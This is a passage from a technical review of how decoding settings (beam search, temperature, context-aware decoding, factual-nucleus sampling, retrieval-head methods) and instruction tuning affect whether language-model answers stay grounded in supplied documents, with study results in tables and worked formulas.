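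These tests make it unlikely that the advantage over sampling is due to chance, but it may still be small. Many of the measures are also poor. One scored no better than guessing, on average, when Kulkarni and colleagues compared it with human labels. The model judge's scores matched human labels best and also showed an effect of decoding, which makes the overall result more convincing.

It is less clear whether beam search is better than greedy decoding. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which beam search produced more factual summaries than other strategies, especially random sampling. It describes greedy summaries as similar in wording to beam search summaries but less consistent with the source, and attributes this to greedy decoding picking the most probable token at each step. In the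 image test with Qwen2.5-VL, however, the two methods had the same hallucination rate, and judges scored the greedy answers slightly higher.

The type of task may explain this. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), beam search works extremely well when the input largely determines the output, as in translation, speech recognition and summarization, but performs poorly in open-ended writing. Answering from supplied documents is closer to summarization, especially if a single passage states the answer.

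Earlier work found that text quality drops when the beam is very wide, and *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models* (Cohen and Beck, 2019) studied this drop on three text-generation tasks. Stolfo's gains up to a width of 10 therefore don't imply that a width of 100 would help more.

### Does temperature 0 reduce fabrication?

A common recommendation for factual work is to set the temperature to 0. Roig's study of 35 models is the largest recent test of it on questions about documents. The four temperatures were 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Counting every combination of model, document length and hardware separately gives 90 cases:

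| Measure | Cases where 0 was best | Cases where 0.4, 0.7 or 1 was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding a stated fact | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Combining facts from several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig concludes that temperature 0 can increase hallucination for the majority of models. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it compares one setting with the best of three others. Temperature 0 had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance. The other three settings shared the remaining 53%, so unless one of them accounts for nearly all of those cases, 0 was best more often than any other temperature.

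The differences are also small. Roig reports each model's fabrication rate at the temperature and on the hardware where it was most accurate, and again where it fabricated least. With 32,000 tokens of documents, switching from the most accurate setting to the least fabricating one lowers the rate by a median of 0.2 percentage points. The largest drop is 3.5 points, from 53.0% to 49.5% for Llama 3.1 70B. The choice of model matters far more, since the models' lowest fabrication rates range from about 1% to 78%.

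Random variation between runs accounts for some of these differences. At temperature 0, Qwen3 235B had fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers of the same type. Unlike most models, DeepSeek V3.1 had a higher fabrication rate at temperature 1 (9.8%) than at temperature 0 (7.7%) when given 128,000 tokens of documents.

Temperature can affect long answers differently from Roig's short ones, because they contain more draws. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested four models of about 7 billion parameters on two sets of health questions with long answers. They broke each answer and its supporting text into simple facts, each linking two things by a relation, and scored how similar the two collections were. A score of 1 is a perfect match. These are the averages for 400 questions from MesaQA, a set of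 consumer health questions:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (tuned) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 7B (tuned) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B (tuned) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Falcon 7B (baseline) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Falcon 7B, which the study doesn't list among its instruction-tuned models, lost much more than the others. The same was true on the other question set, where its score fell from 0.56 to 0.46. One plausible reason is that instruction tuning concentrates probability on fewer tokens, so a higher temperature changes the output less. If so, Stolfo's results may overstate how much sampling affects today's assistants, since Pythia 12B is a base model.

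Temperature 1 gave the lowest similarity to the supporting text for all four models on both question sets. The highest similarity usually came at 0.3, and came at temperature 0 in only one of the eight cases. The differences among the lower temperatures are mostly too small to trust, and similarity doesn't measure the share of sentences that are supported. Still, the results suggest that a little randomness doesn't reduce groundedness, while sampling at temperature 1 reduces it slightly.

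Smaller studies of related tasks disagree about the direction of the effect:

- *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B describe molecules, and found that factual consistency fell as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9.
- In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (2025), a study of creativity and hallucination, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.4 reduced the rate of what it calls defective hallucinations in every model tested. The largest change was for GPT-4o mini, from 5.0% to 4.5%.
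- In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents. The average number of detected hallucinations fell from 2.48 per document at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1. With a full set of safeguards, it rose from 0.12 to 0.24.

The counts in *Grounded Optimization* imply only 25 documents per setting, and without safeguards the results varied so much between documents that the fall could easily be chance. The paper also describes the fall cautiously.

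Fan and colleagues found that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination rates in HalluHard. They also cite a 2025 study in which setting the temperature to 0 didn't significantly reduce hallucinations. These tests suggest that temperature has little effect on how well current instruction-tuned models keep to their sources.

### Endless repetition

Temperature has more effect on whether a model finishes its answer. At temperature 0, some models repeat a phrase or sentence until they reach the maximum length. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) attributes this to self-reinforcement, in which text that already appears in the prompt or answer becomes more probable, so each repetition makes the next one more likely. Greedy decoding stays in the loop because it follows only one path and always takes the most probable token, while sampling will eventually draw a different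 one.

The tendency that makes beam search quote its documents can therefore also make a model quote itself. Roig counted answers that were still running at the maximum length as failures of this kind. They were rare with 32,000 tokens of documents but more common with longer ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed in this way:

| Model | Document tokens | Temperature 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
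|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3 4B (later version) | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

For GLM 4.7, endless repetition was 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at temperature 1. This was the highest ratio in the study, but it amounted to about 2.5 more failures per 100 answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a ratio of only 7, but 12 more failures per 100 answers. Roig calculates that even GLM 4.7's rate of 0.29% with 128,000 tokens would cause about 640 failed queries a month in an organization where 1,000 people each asked ten questions a day.

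A groundedness score can miss repetition. If a model copies a sentence from a document 50 times, a checker that scores each sentence separately will mark all 50 as grounded.

Models that reason at length before answering are especially prone to looping. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested them on competition mathematics at temperature 0 and counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped on some problems, including models whose ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts barely looped. Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family.

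Like raising the temperature, a repetition penalty can reduce looping. It lowers the scores of tokens that would continue a repeated sequence. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested very long outputs and found that one such penalty cut the share that looped at temperature 1 from 95–100% to 27–38%. The penalty had this effect with every sampling rule it was combined with, whether the rule kept only the most likely tokens or also allowed unlikely ones. The judged quality of the text hardly changed, so the penalty mostly replaced repetition with more varied writing of about the same quality.

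None of these studies measured how a repetition penalty affects groundedness. If the penalty also applies to text in the prompt, it could make a model less likely to repeat the exact names and figures that a grounded answer has to take from its documents.

### Which settings can users choose?

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can usually choose any of these settings, but developers who use a commercial model often have less control. In tests published in February 2026, Fan and colleagues couldn't set the temperature of OpenAI's GPT models. They left Gemini at its default of 1 because Google strongly recommends this for Gemini 3 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. They set most of the other models to 0. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* left DeepSeek-R1 out of its comparison because the model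 has no temperature setting.

Beam search had the best groundedness in Stolfo's test, but few users of current assistants can try it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes it as largely abandoned in conversational systems as of 2026, because it performs poorly in open-ended writing and makes outputs too alike. A developer who receives only the finished text can't add beam search afterwards, since it requires the probabilities of many partial answers.

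Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a balance between accuracy, fabrication and endless repetition. That is reasonable for long documents, where repetition is a risk. With short documents, most models in Roig's study rarely got stuck repeating themselves, and a temperature of 0 was more often the most accurate setting.

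## Can a decoding method be designed to keep an answer to its source?

Several decoding methods make answers follow their source documents more closely. The gains are largest on short questions about deliberately altered facts. They are smaller on long answers, and in one direct comparison on ASQA, the best-known method did no better than beam search. Most of these methods need the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

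### Context-aware decoding

Suppose a user asks how many World Cups Argentina has won, and the document in the prompt lists 1978, 1986 and 2022. An early Llama model still answered "Two", which was right until the 2022 tournament. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use this example to introduce context-aware decoding. It runs the model twice for each token, once with the documents in the prompt and once without them, and favors tokens that the documents made more likely:

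p(y) ∝ p(y | documents, question) × [p(y | documents, question) ÷ p(y | question)]^a

Both predictions also take in the answer so far. The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. With a = 0.5 and invented probabilities, and with all other tokens treated as one, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | "Two" | "Three" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the document | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
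| Probability without it | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Square root of the ratio | 0.79 | 2.83 | 0.82 |
| First row × third row | 0.395 | 1.131 | 0.082 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

Greedy decoding would choose "Two" from the first row and "Three" from the last. Sampling also works on the corrected probabilities.

Shi and colleagues set a to 0.5 for summaries and to 1 for questions whose documents contradict the model. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions with a false answer planted in each document, Llama 30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 37.7% with the correction. FLAN-T5 11B, an instruction-tuned model, rose only from 73.0% to 77.1% because it already followed most of the documents. Among OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the larger ones gained more on NQ-Swap, which fits the tendency of larger models to depart from documents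 that contradict them.

### When the document is wrong, or the model was already right

The formula works the same way whether or not the document is true. If the document wrongly said that Argentina had won four times, and "Four" had the probabilities that "Three" has in the table, "Four" would get 70%. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) presents another way to strengthen the influence of retrieved text, and warns that doing so can amplify incorrect or harmful content when the document collection is polluted.

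If an irrelevant document leaves the model's prediction unchanged, the ratio is 1 and the document does no harm. But even irrelevant text tends to make its own words more likely, and the formula magnifies that effect.

Context-aware decoding can also make a correct answer wrong when the document agrees with the model. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team has won. The passage says that the university holds the two longest winning streaks, the longest of which was 111 games. Qwen3 8B correctly answered "111", but context-aware decoding changed this to "two".

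The formula can produce such an error when the model already gives the right answer a high probability without the passage. For example, suppose "111" has a probability of 0.70 with or without the passage, while the passage raises "two" from 0.01 to 0.20. With a = 0.5, "111" falls to 0.42 and "two" rises to 0.54. The formula doesn't boost "111", the right answer, because the passage didn't make it more likely.

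*Accept or Repair* measured both effects on six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Score on altered passages | Score on ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Instruction to use only the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Correction only where needed | 72.8 | 77.0 |

On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding turned about 12% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The average score fell by much less, partly because it gives credit for partial matches and partly because some wrong answers improved. With Llama 3.1 70B, context-aware decoding and ordinary sampling both scored 68.9 overall, while simply telling the model to answer from the passage gave 73.4.

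The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, which keeps the model's first answer if its words occur in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements with contrastive decoding, the general name for methods that compare two predictions in this way. The model processes 1.71 times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling. Matching words works for a name, a number or a single simple sentence, but long answers paraphrase and combine facts, and *Accept or Repair* acknowledges that they would need a different test.

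Retrieved documents can also contradict each other, and comparing a model's output with all the documents to its output with none doesn't help to choose between them. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Li, Khondaker and colleagues built a test from 568 invented company facts, such as a grocery chain's 8% reduction in food waste. Each question comes with a correct document and others that are outdated, wrong or irrelevant.

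One decoding method asks the model whether each document contains enough information to answer. At every token, it combines the model's answer with how sharply each document narrows the model's prediction, then contrasts a favored document with a disfavored one. It had the best result in 28 of 30 settings. However, a document that makes the model confident may still be wrong, since an outdated report can state its figure as firmly as a current one. The test also leaves out questions that require several documents, which are common in long-form answering.

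### Context-aware decoding on long answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison for long answers in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on ASQA answers, decoded from the trained model in three ways, and scored support with the entailment model that Stolfo used. The last column comes from ConFiQA, a set of questions with altered passages.

| Decoding | Support score, ASQA | Expected strings found, ASQA | Answers matching the altered passage |
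|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 57.5 | 41.9 | 34.6 |
| Context-aware, greedy | 66.2 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Beam search, width 3 | 66.5 | 44.6 | 59.7 |

Context-aware decoding and beam search both clearly beat greedy decoding, and beam search also found more of the expected strings. On a second measure of support, beam search was also slightly ahead on ASQA, but context-aware decoding did better on the altered passages. These results come from one model trained on one question set, so they don't settle which method is better. Still, a gain over greedy decoding is a weak argument for a new method, since beam search might provide the same gain.

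On a general instruction-tuned model, the effect on long answers was smaller. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct claims taken from five retrieved passages for each ASQA question. Context-aware decoding raised the share of expected strings that appeared in its answers from 52.5% to 56.2%, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. A version of the model they had trained to keep to supplied claims reached 61.5%. In a task about people's birthplaces, context-aware decoding lowered the share of true claims from 65.9% to 63.6%, which is within the margin of error. Neither measure shows how many sentences the passages supported.

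The benefit also depends on the model. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) tested systems that search several times before giving a short answer. On HotpotQA, context-aware decoding raised the score of Qwen2 7B Instruct from 19.5 to 28.5, while the largest gain for a Llama model on any question set was 1.3 points, and some decoding methods lowered its score. Qwen also followed the required output format better, so its gain may not come entirely from closer reading.

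### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, start from the idea that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can still become a true sentence, but the next few words will make it true or false. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the pool of candidate tokens as a sentence proceeds. For the t-th token in a sentence, the pool covers a total probability of

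p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

Here p is the starting value, λ is the factor by which it shrinks at each token, and ω is a floor. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the pool covers 90% of the probability at the first token, 59% at the fifth and 35% at the tenth, and it reaches the 30% floor at the twelfth. A full stop resets the pool to 90%.

The method was tested on a base model with 1.3 billion parameters that continued short prompts. A named entity, such as a person or place, counted as an error if it didn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article.

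| Decoding | Wrong named entities | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 7.1% |

The method kept most of greedy decoding's accuracy with much less repetition. But the model had no documents to read, so the experiment measured factuality rather than groundedness. A narrower pool, like a low temperature, favors the model's top token even when that token is wrong, as "Two" is in the Argentina example. The assumption about word order fails in a sentence such as "Wright King played Galen", where the fact most likely to be wrong comes first, when the pool is widest. Current instruction-tuned models also lose little groundedness to sampling, so this method can recover less.

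### RHIO and retrieval heads

A language model contains many attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some, called retrieval heads, mainly copy material from the context. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) switched off up to 100 of these heads in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The more they switched off, the less faithful the long answers became, while switching off randomly chosen other heads made no significant difference. The resulting errors were similar in kind to those the models ordinarily make.

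Their method, RHIO, uses those errors as training material:

1. Switch off the 100 strongest retrieval heads and have the model answer questions from documents. This produces realistic unfaithful answers.
2. Train the intact model on good answers that follow a "faithful" marker and on the bad answers that follow an "unfaithful" marker.
3. When answering a new question, run the model with each marker. Multiply the token scores from the faithful run by 1.2 and subtract 0.2 times the scores from the unfaithful run.

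Contrasting a model with a faulty version of itself can work without training. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares the ordinary model with a copy whose retrieval heads are switched off.

Huang and colleagues tested RHIO on GroundBench, a collection of five sets of long-answer questions whose documents contain the information needed. An entailment model checked every statement. The average percentages supported were:

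| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| Trained on good and unfaithful answers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| The same, with contrast while decoding | 82.4 | 83.8 |

RHIO is mainly a training method, because its contrastive decoding accounts for only about a quarter of the 7B Llama model's gain and a third of the 13B model's. Context-aware decoding did slightly worse than RHIO's contrastive decoding. GPT-4o scored 82.3. The Llama answers were all sampled at temperature 1, and there was no comparison with beam search.

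The gain came with some loss of completeness. On ELI5-WebGPT, whose questions ask for simple explanations, the 13B model covered 48.1% of the reference answers' claims without the contrast and 42.8% with it. Human raters gave RHIO 3.8 out of 5 for completeness and GPT-4o 4.2, although they judged similar shares of their answers fully supported (87.5% and 86.5%, respectively). They gave the model trained only on good answers 3.2, so RHIO as a whole did not simply make answers less complete. Still, the 13B result is a reason to check coverage whenever a decoding method raises a support score.

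### Guiding each token with a support checker

A system can also run an entailment model while still writing the answer. Ordinary entailment models are designed for whole sentences, so earlier "lookahead" methods completed the text for every candidate token and checked the result. This is slow and can penalize a good token for an error in the trial completion.

Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, instead trained a checker with 1 billion parameters to judge unfinished text. If a summary so far reads "Former goalkeeper", the checker estimates separately whether the source supports continuing with "Jeremy" or "Nicky". When the estimated probability of support, p, is below 0.5, the program changes the token's score:

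new score = old score + λ × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, this divides the token's odds by nine. Tokens with p above 0.5 keep their scores. The table shows results for instruction-tuned Llama models on XSum, a set of BBC news articles to summarize. Higher fluency scores are better.

| Model and decoding | Supported sentences | Fluency | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 66.7% | 91.4 | 1.7 |
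| 1B, context-aware | 70.1% | 90.8 | 13.3 |
| 1B, lookahead | 70.9% | 89.4 | 114.1 |
| 1B, prefix checker | 74.8% | 89.6 | 4.8 |
| 3B, ordinary | 76.2% | 91.6 | 3.1 |
| 3B, prefix checker | 82.4% | 91.2 | 5.4 |
| 8B, ordinary | 81.5% | 91.3 | 5.3 |
| 8B, prefix checker | 87.0% | 91.3 | 7.2 |

The checker helped at every size and hardly affected fluency in the two larger models. For the smallest model, though, switching to a 3B model without the checker would have been faster and slightly better than adding the checker. The 3B model with the checker matched the 8B model without it in speed and support and used half the memory, but it scored 2 points lower on a second set of news articles.

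Another entailment model did the scoring, so the guided summaries could have scored well partly because they suit such models. This is less of a worry because GPT-4.1 also preferred them at every size. The checker also misses many errors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 48 out of 100 on errors that people had marked in model-written summaries, and it was weakest near the start of a sentence.

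Much of the extra time that context-aware decoding takes is probably due to the software. According to *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), the second run repeats the question and answer but not the documents. With 2,000 tokens of documents, a 20-token question and a 200-token answer, that adds only about 10% to the tokens processed. Running the model twice for each token might double the time, but wouldn't by itself make it eight times as long.

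Checking larger pieces of text requires fewer decisions. The method in *Lookback Lens* (2024) samples several possible continuations of a few tokens each and picks one using a classifier based on the model's attention patterns. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* works sentence by sentence, keeping the three best partial answers and trying three next sentences for each. With a model trained for the purpose, this raised the ASQA support score from 79.4 with ordinary beam search to 82.0, and the share of expected strings found in the answers from 43.7% to 45.8%. The "faithfulness score" used to rank the sentences is the average log probability of their tokens, so this search may favor copied text, as beam search does.

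### Working without the model's probabilities

Context-aware decoding, factual-nucleus sampling and the prefix checker all need the scores of many candidate tokens at each step. RHIO and *DeCoRe* also need access to the model's internals to switch off attention heads, and *Lookback Lens* needs the model's attention patterns. These methods, like beam search, do not work with a commercial service that returns only finished text.

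*CaLM* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checks the finished text with a second model. A large model answers with citations, then a smaller one answers the same question using only the documents the large model cited. If the two answers share enough wording, the system accepts the large model's answer. Otherwise it keeps the parts they agree on, fetches more documents and tries again, for up to four rounds.

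On ASQA, this raised the share of expected strings in GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers from 41.9% to 45.0%, but the share of statements that their citations supported stayed at 78%. For Google's text-unicorn, the share of expected strings rose from 39.8% to 44.2% and the share of supported statements from 68.0% to 72.4%. On ELI5, text-unicorn's share of supported statements rose from 32% to 44%, while its coverage of the reference claims stayed at 12%.

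On a set of questions with list answers, a 13-billion-parameter checking model worked better than a 70-billion-parameter one from the same family. Hsu and colleagues argue that small models suit the job because they rely less on parametric knowledge, so they struggle to reach the right answer when the citations don't contain it. The method can take up to seven model calls for one answer, and it will accept a mistake that the answering and checking models both make.

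## Does instruction tuning make answers more grounded?

In Stolfo's comparison, instruction tuning made answers better grounded, but in other experiments it led models to rely less on their documents. Much of the difference seems to come from the training examples. Training a model on questions that it can't answer without the documents teaches it to use them, while training it on questions that it can already answer teaches it to use its memory.

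### Tuned models and their base versions

On ASQA, Stolfo compared several base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions answered correctly more often, and a larger share of their sentences had support in the retrieved paragraphs or the training data. The pattern held across model families and sizes.

The comparison doesn't show which part of the tuning helped, because each developer used different training examples. Stolfo also didn't search those examples for support for the answers, so the true gain may be somewhat larger than measured.

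It's also unclear whether the tuned models rely more on the retrieved documents. As with larger models, some of the gain could come from better recall of the training text. That text probably overlaps with the retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, so the test is weak evidence of which source a tuned model uses when the two disagree.

### A trade-off between following instructions and faithfulness

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Dancing in Chains* that general instruction tuning can undo a model's training to stick to source documents. They first trained LLaMA 7B to answer questions from passages and to summarize news articles. They then trained it on about 257,000 general requests and responses from public collections. GPT-4 rated how well the model followed open-ended instructions, and an entailment model measured faithfulness by checking whether the documents supported the model's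 free-form answers.

The score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.55 on free-form tasks (summaries and full-sentence answers). Faithfulness fell only slightly when the model extracted a short answer from a passage. The prompts for all these tasks told the model not to add new information, so the model broke this instruction more often even though it got better at following instructions in general.

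Longer answers explain only part of the drop in faithfulness. The general responses averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries and 23 for the full-sentence answers. The model's own answers grew longer as it trained on these general responses, but faithfulness also fell substantially among answers no longer than the reference answer.

The answers' overlap in wording with the reference answers fell only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed most of the problem.

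The model had already had special training in using documents, so the experiment doesn't show that instruction tuning makes a base model less faithful. Wu and colleagues also removed every example with documents from the general data. The model therefore got no further practice at using them, and some of the loss in faithfulness may be ordinary forgetting.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with Vicuna 7B, a version of LLaMA 7B tuned on conversations with ChatGPT. Training it on the document tasks raised its faithfulness but cut its instruction-following score from 0.79 to 0.49. Shorter answers explained only part of this drop, since the score still fell by 22% among answers whose length had hardly changed, compared with 37% overall.

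The table shows these results alongside two attempts to avoid the trade-off:

| Further training of Vicuna 7B | Faithfulness, free-form answers | Faithfulness, extracted answers | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Document tasks mixed with general requests | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixed, then RESET | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
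| Mixed, then RESET with fewer examples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Vicuna's starting score of 0.10 on extracted answers makes its reading comprehension look worse than it was, because the model often didn't follow the format specified in the prompt.

Mixing the two kinds of data removed most of the trade-off. Compared with training on document tasks alone, it lowered faithfulness on free-form answers by 0.02 and recovered 0.26 of the 0.30 lost in following instructions. The trade-off therefore seems to come mainly from training on one kind of task at a time, rather than from a fundamental incompatibility between the two skills.

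### RESET

RESET, the remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, starts from the model trained on mixed data and has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of the training prompts and have the model write seven answers to each, using different sampling settings.
2. Score every answer with automatic judges.
3. Keep the best answer to each prompt.
4. Train the model briefly on the answers kept, 8,000 in the standard version.

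For prompts with documents, the score is

score = task performance + 2 × faithfulness

Suppose one summary scores 0.4 for similarity to the reference and 0.6 for faithfulness, while another scores 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 1.6 and 2.1, so RESET keeps the second, which is less like the reference but better supported. For general requests, the instruction-following score replaces faithfulness.

A stricter version sampled more answers and kept only 2,000 of them, yet it had the highest faithfulness on free-form answers. The quality of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number.

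The same kind of entailment score was used both to select the training answers and to grade the final model, so some of the gain could come from writing in a way that suits the scorer. Wu and colleagues partly address this by testing on sets left out of training. On one of them, a set of long documents to summarize, the stricter version raised faithfulness from 0.80 to 0.95. But the scorer was still the same, and no people rated the answers. The study also didn't cover long-form question answering, so it is uncertain how much RESET would help on a set like ASQA.

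### Reliance on documents rises and then falls

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested models throughout instruction tuning instead of only before and after. They trained Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on public instruction sets and tested them every 50 steps on passages that contradict common knowledge. For example, one passage describes an earthquake in 2030 after which Afghanistan moves its capital to Herat. When asked for the capital, a model that relies on the passage answers Herat, while one that relies on memory answers Kabul.

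The tests also included 500 biographies with altered details and a task with famous quotations. For example, a model might have to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

For Llama 2 7B, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from about 30% to 60% early in tuning, then fell to about 35%. Goyal and colleagues call this rise and fall context-parametric inversion. They found it in all three model families and with all three instruction sets they used. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied text didn't prevent the fall.

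Meanwhile, the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept rising. The reading test, SQuAD, supplies a passage that contains the answer word for word. Because these passages are true, a model can often answer correctly from memory, so a developer could see the score improve without noticing that the model was using its documents less.

The final 35% is slightly above the 30% at the start. This makes the finding easier to reconcile with Stolfo's, because a tuned model can rely on its documents less than it did halfway through tuning but no less than its base version does. Stolfo's test also used ordinary documents, whereas these prompts all contradicted what the models had learned.

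### Which examples cause the fall?

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the training data. Most of these experiments used Llama 2 7B and Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Did reliance on the prompt fall after its initial rise? |
|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | Yes |
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or capitals, tested on capitals | Yes |
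| Only the Alpaca examples that include a context, about 30% of the set | Yes |
| SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer | Yes |
| Alpaca without the 25% of examples easiest to answer without their context | Barely |
| SQuAD without the 25% easiest to answer without their passage | No |

The second row makes it unlikely that the model had memorized facts about the test questions during tuning. The peak also came well before the model had seen all the training data once, which is too early for ordinary overfitting.

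The most informative comparison is between the two versions of SQuAD. In both, every example includes a passage that contains the answer, but the model's reliance on the prompt fell only when it was trained on the version with answers it could predict without the passage. Adding documents to the training data is therefore not enough to maintain this reliance if the model can predict the answers without them.

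To find the easy examples, the researchers hid the context and measured how unlikely each correct answer was according to the model. If an answer was still likely, the model had probably learned it in training or could guess it. For example, most models can answer which instrument Einstein played without the sentence "Einstein loved playing violin", but they need "Emmy loved playing violin" to answer the same question about Emmy, an unknown person.

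### Why would reliance rise first?

The Emmy and Einstein examples affect training at different times. During training, each example changes the model's weights so that the right answer becomes more probable. If p is the probability that the model already gives to the right answer, the push on that answer's score is

push = 1 − p

An example that the model gets wrong therefore has a large effect, and one that it has mastered has almost none. With invented probabilities, the two examples might develop like this:

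| Example | p early in tuning | Push early | p later | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmy, answerable only from the context | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Einstein, also answerable from memory | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The Emmy example has three times the push of the Einstein example at first, but only a fifth of it later.

The direction of each push depends on where the model can find the answer. Goyal and colleagues analyze a very small model with one layer, which reads a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". Leaving out the small contribution of the relation, the score of an answer is

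score = (attention to context × support from context) + (attention to subject × support from subject)

Attention is the weight the model gives to each part of its input, and the weights must add up to 1. The support from the subject comes from facts about it that the model stored during pretraining.

Suppose the context gives "violin" a support of 4 in both examples. The name "Einstein" gives it 6 because the model's training data included text about Einstein, and "Emmy" gives it 0. With attention split equally, the Einstein score is 5 and the Emmy score is 2. Putting 0.7 of the attention on the context and 0.3 on the name raises the Emmy score to 2.8 but lowers the Einstein score to 4.6. Reversing these weights lowers the Emmy score to 1.2 and raises the Einstein score to 5.4.

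This gives the following account of tuning:

1. At the start, the model does badly on examples like Emmy's. They dominate the training and move attention to the context.
2. The model gets these examples right, so their push fades.
3. Examples like Einstein's now dominate. The model can still become a little surer of their answers by relying on what it remembers, so attention moves back to the subject.
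4. When a later prompt contradicts the model's memory, the model has become more likely to give the remembered answer.

Two other things can strengthen the later shift. Questions with no context, which are common in instruction-tuning datasets, move attention to the subject from the beginning. The model also memorizes facts from its tuning data, and once it has learned that Emmy plays the violin, it can answer without the sentence about her.

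The mathematical proof covers two updates of the one-layer model, at a suitably chosen learning rate. It shows that this mixture of data can produce a rise and a fall, but not that the same process occurs in Llama 2. In a real model trained on Alpaca, average attention to the context did rise and then fall. Goyal and colleagues don't treat this as proof of the cause, because information from the context spreads to other tokens as it passes through the layers. The filtered training sets are better evidence, since the fall largely disappeared when the easy examples were removed.

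### Training on false documents

A natural remedy is to add training examples whose documents contradict the model's memory. If a document gives Chiang Mai as Thailand's capital and the training answer is "Chiang Mai", answering "Bangkok" from memory counts as wrong, so training discourages relying on memory.

Goyal and colleagues expanded the Alpaca instruction set by 10% with passages containing altered names. The model then followed the altered biographies noticeably more often, but it did no better on the quotation task. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, possibly because it had learned to avoid answers that match common knowledge, even though such answers are usually right when the passages are true. Adding only 1% to another instruction set left SQuAD accuracy about the same but hardly helped.

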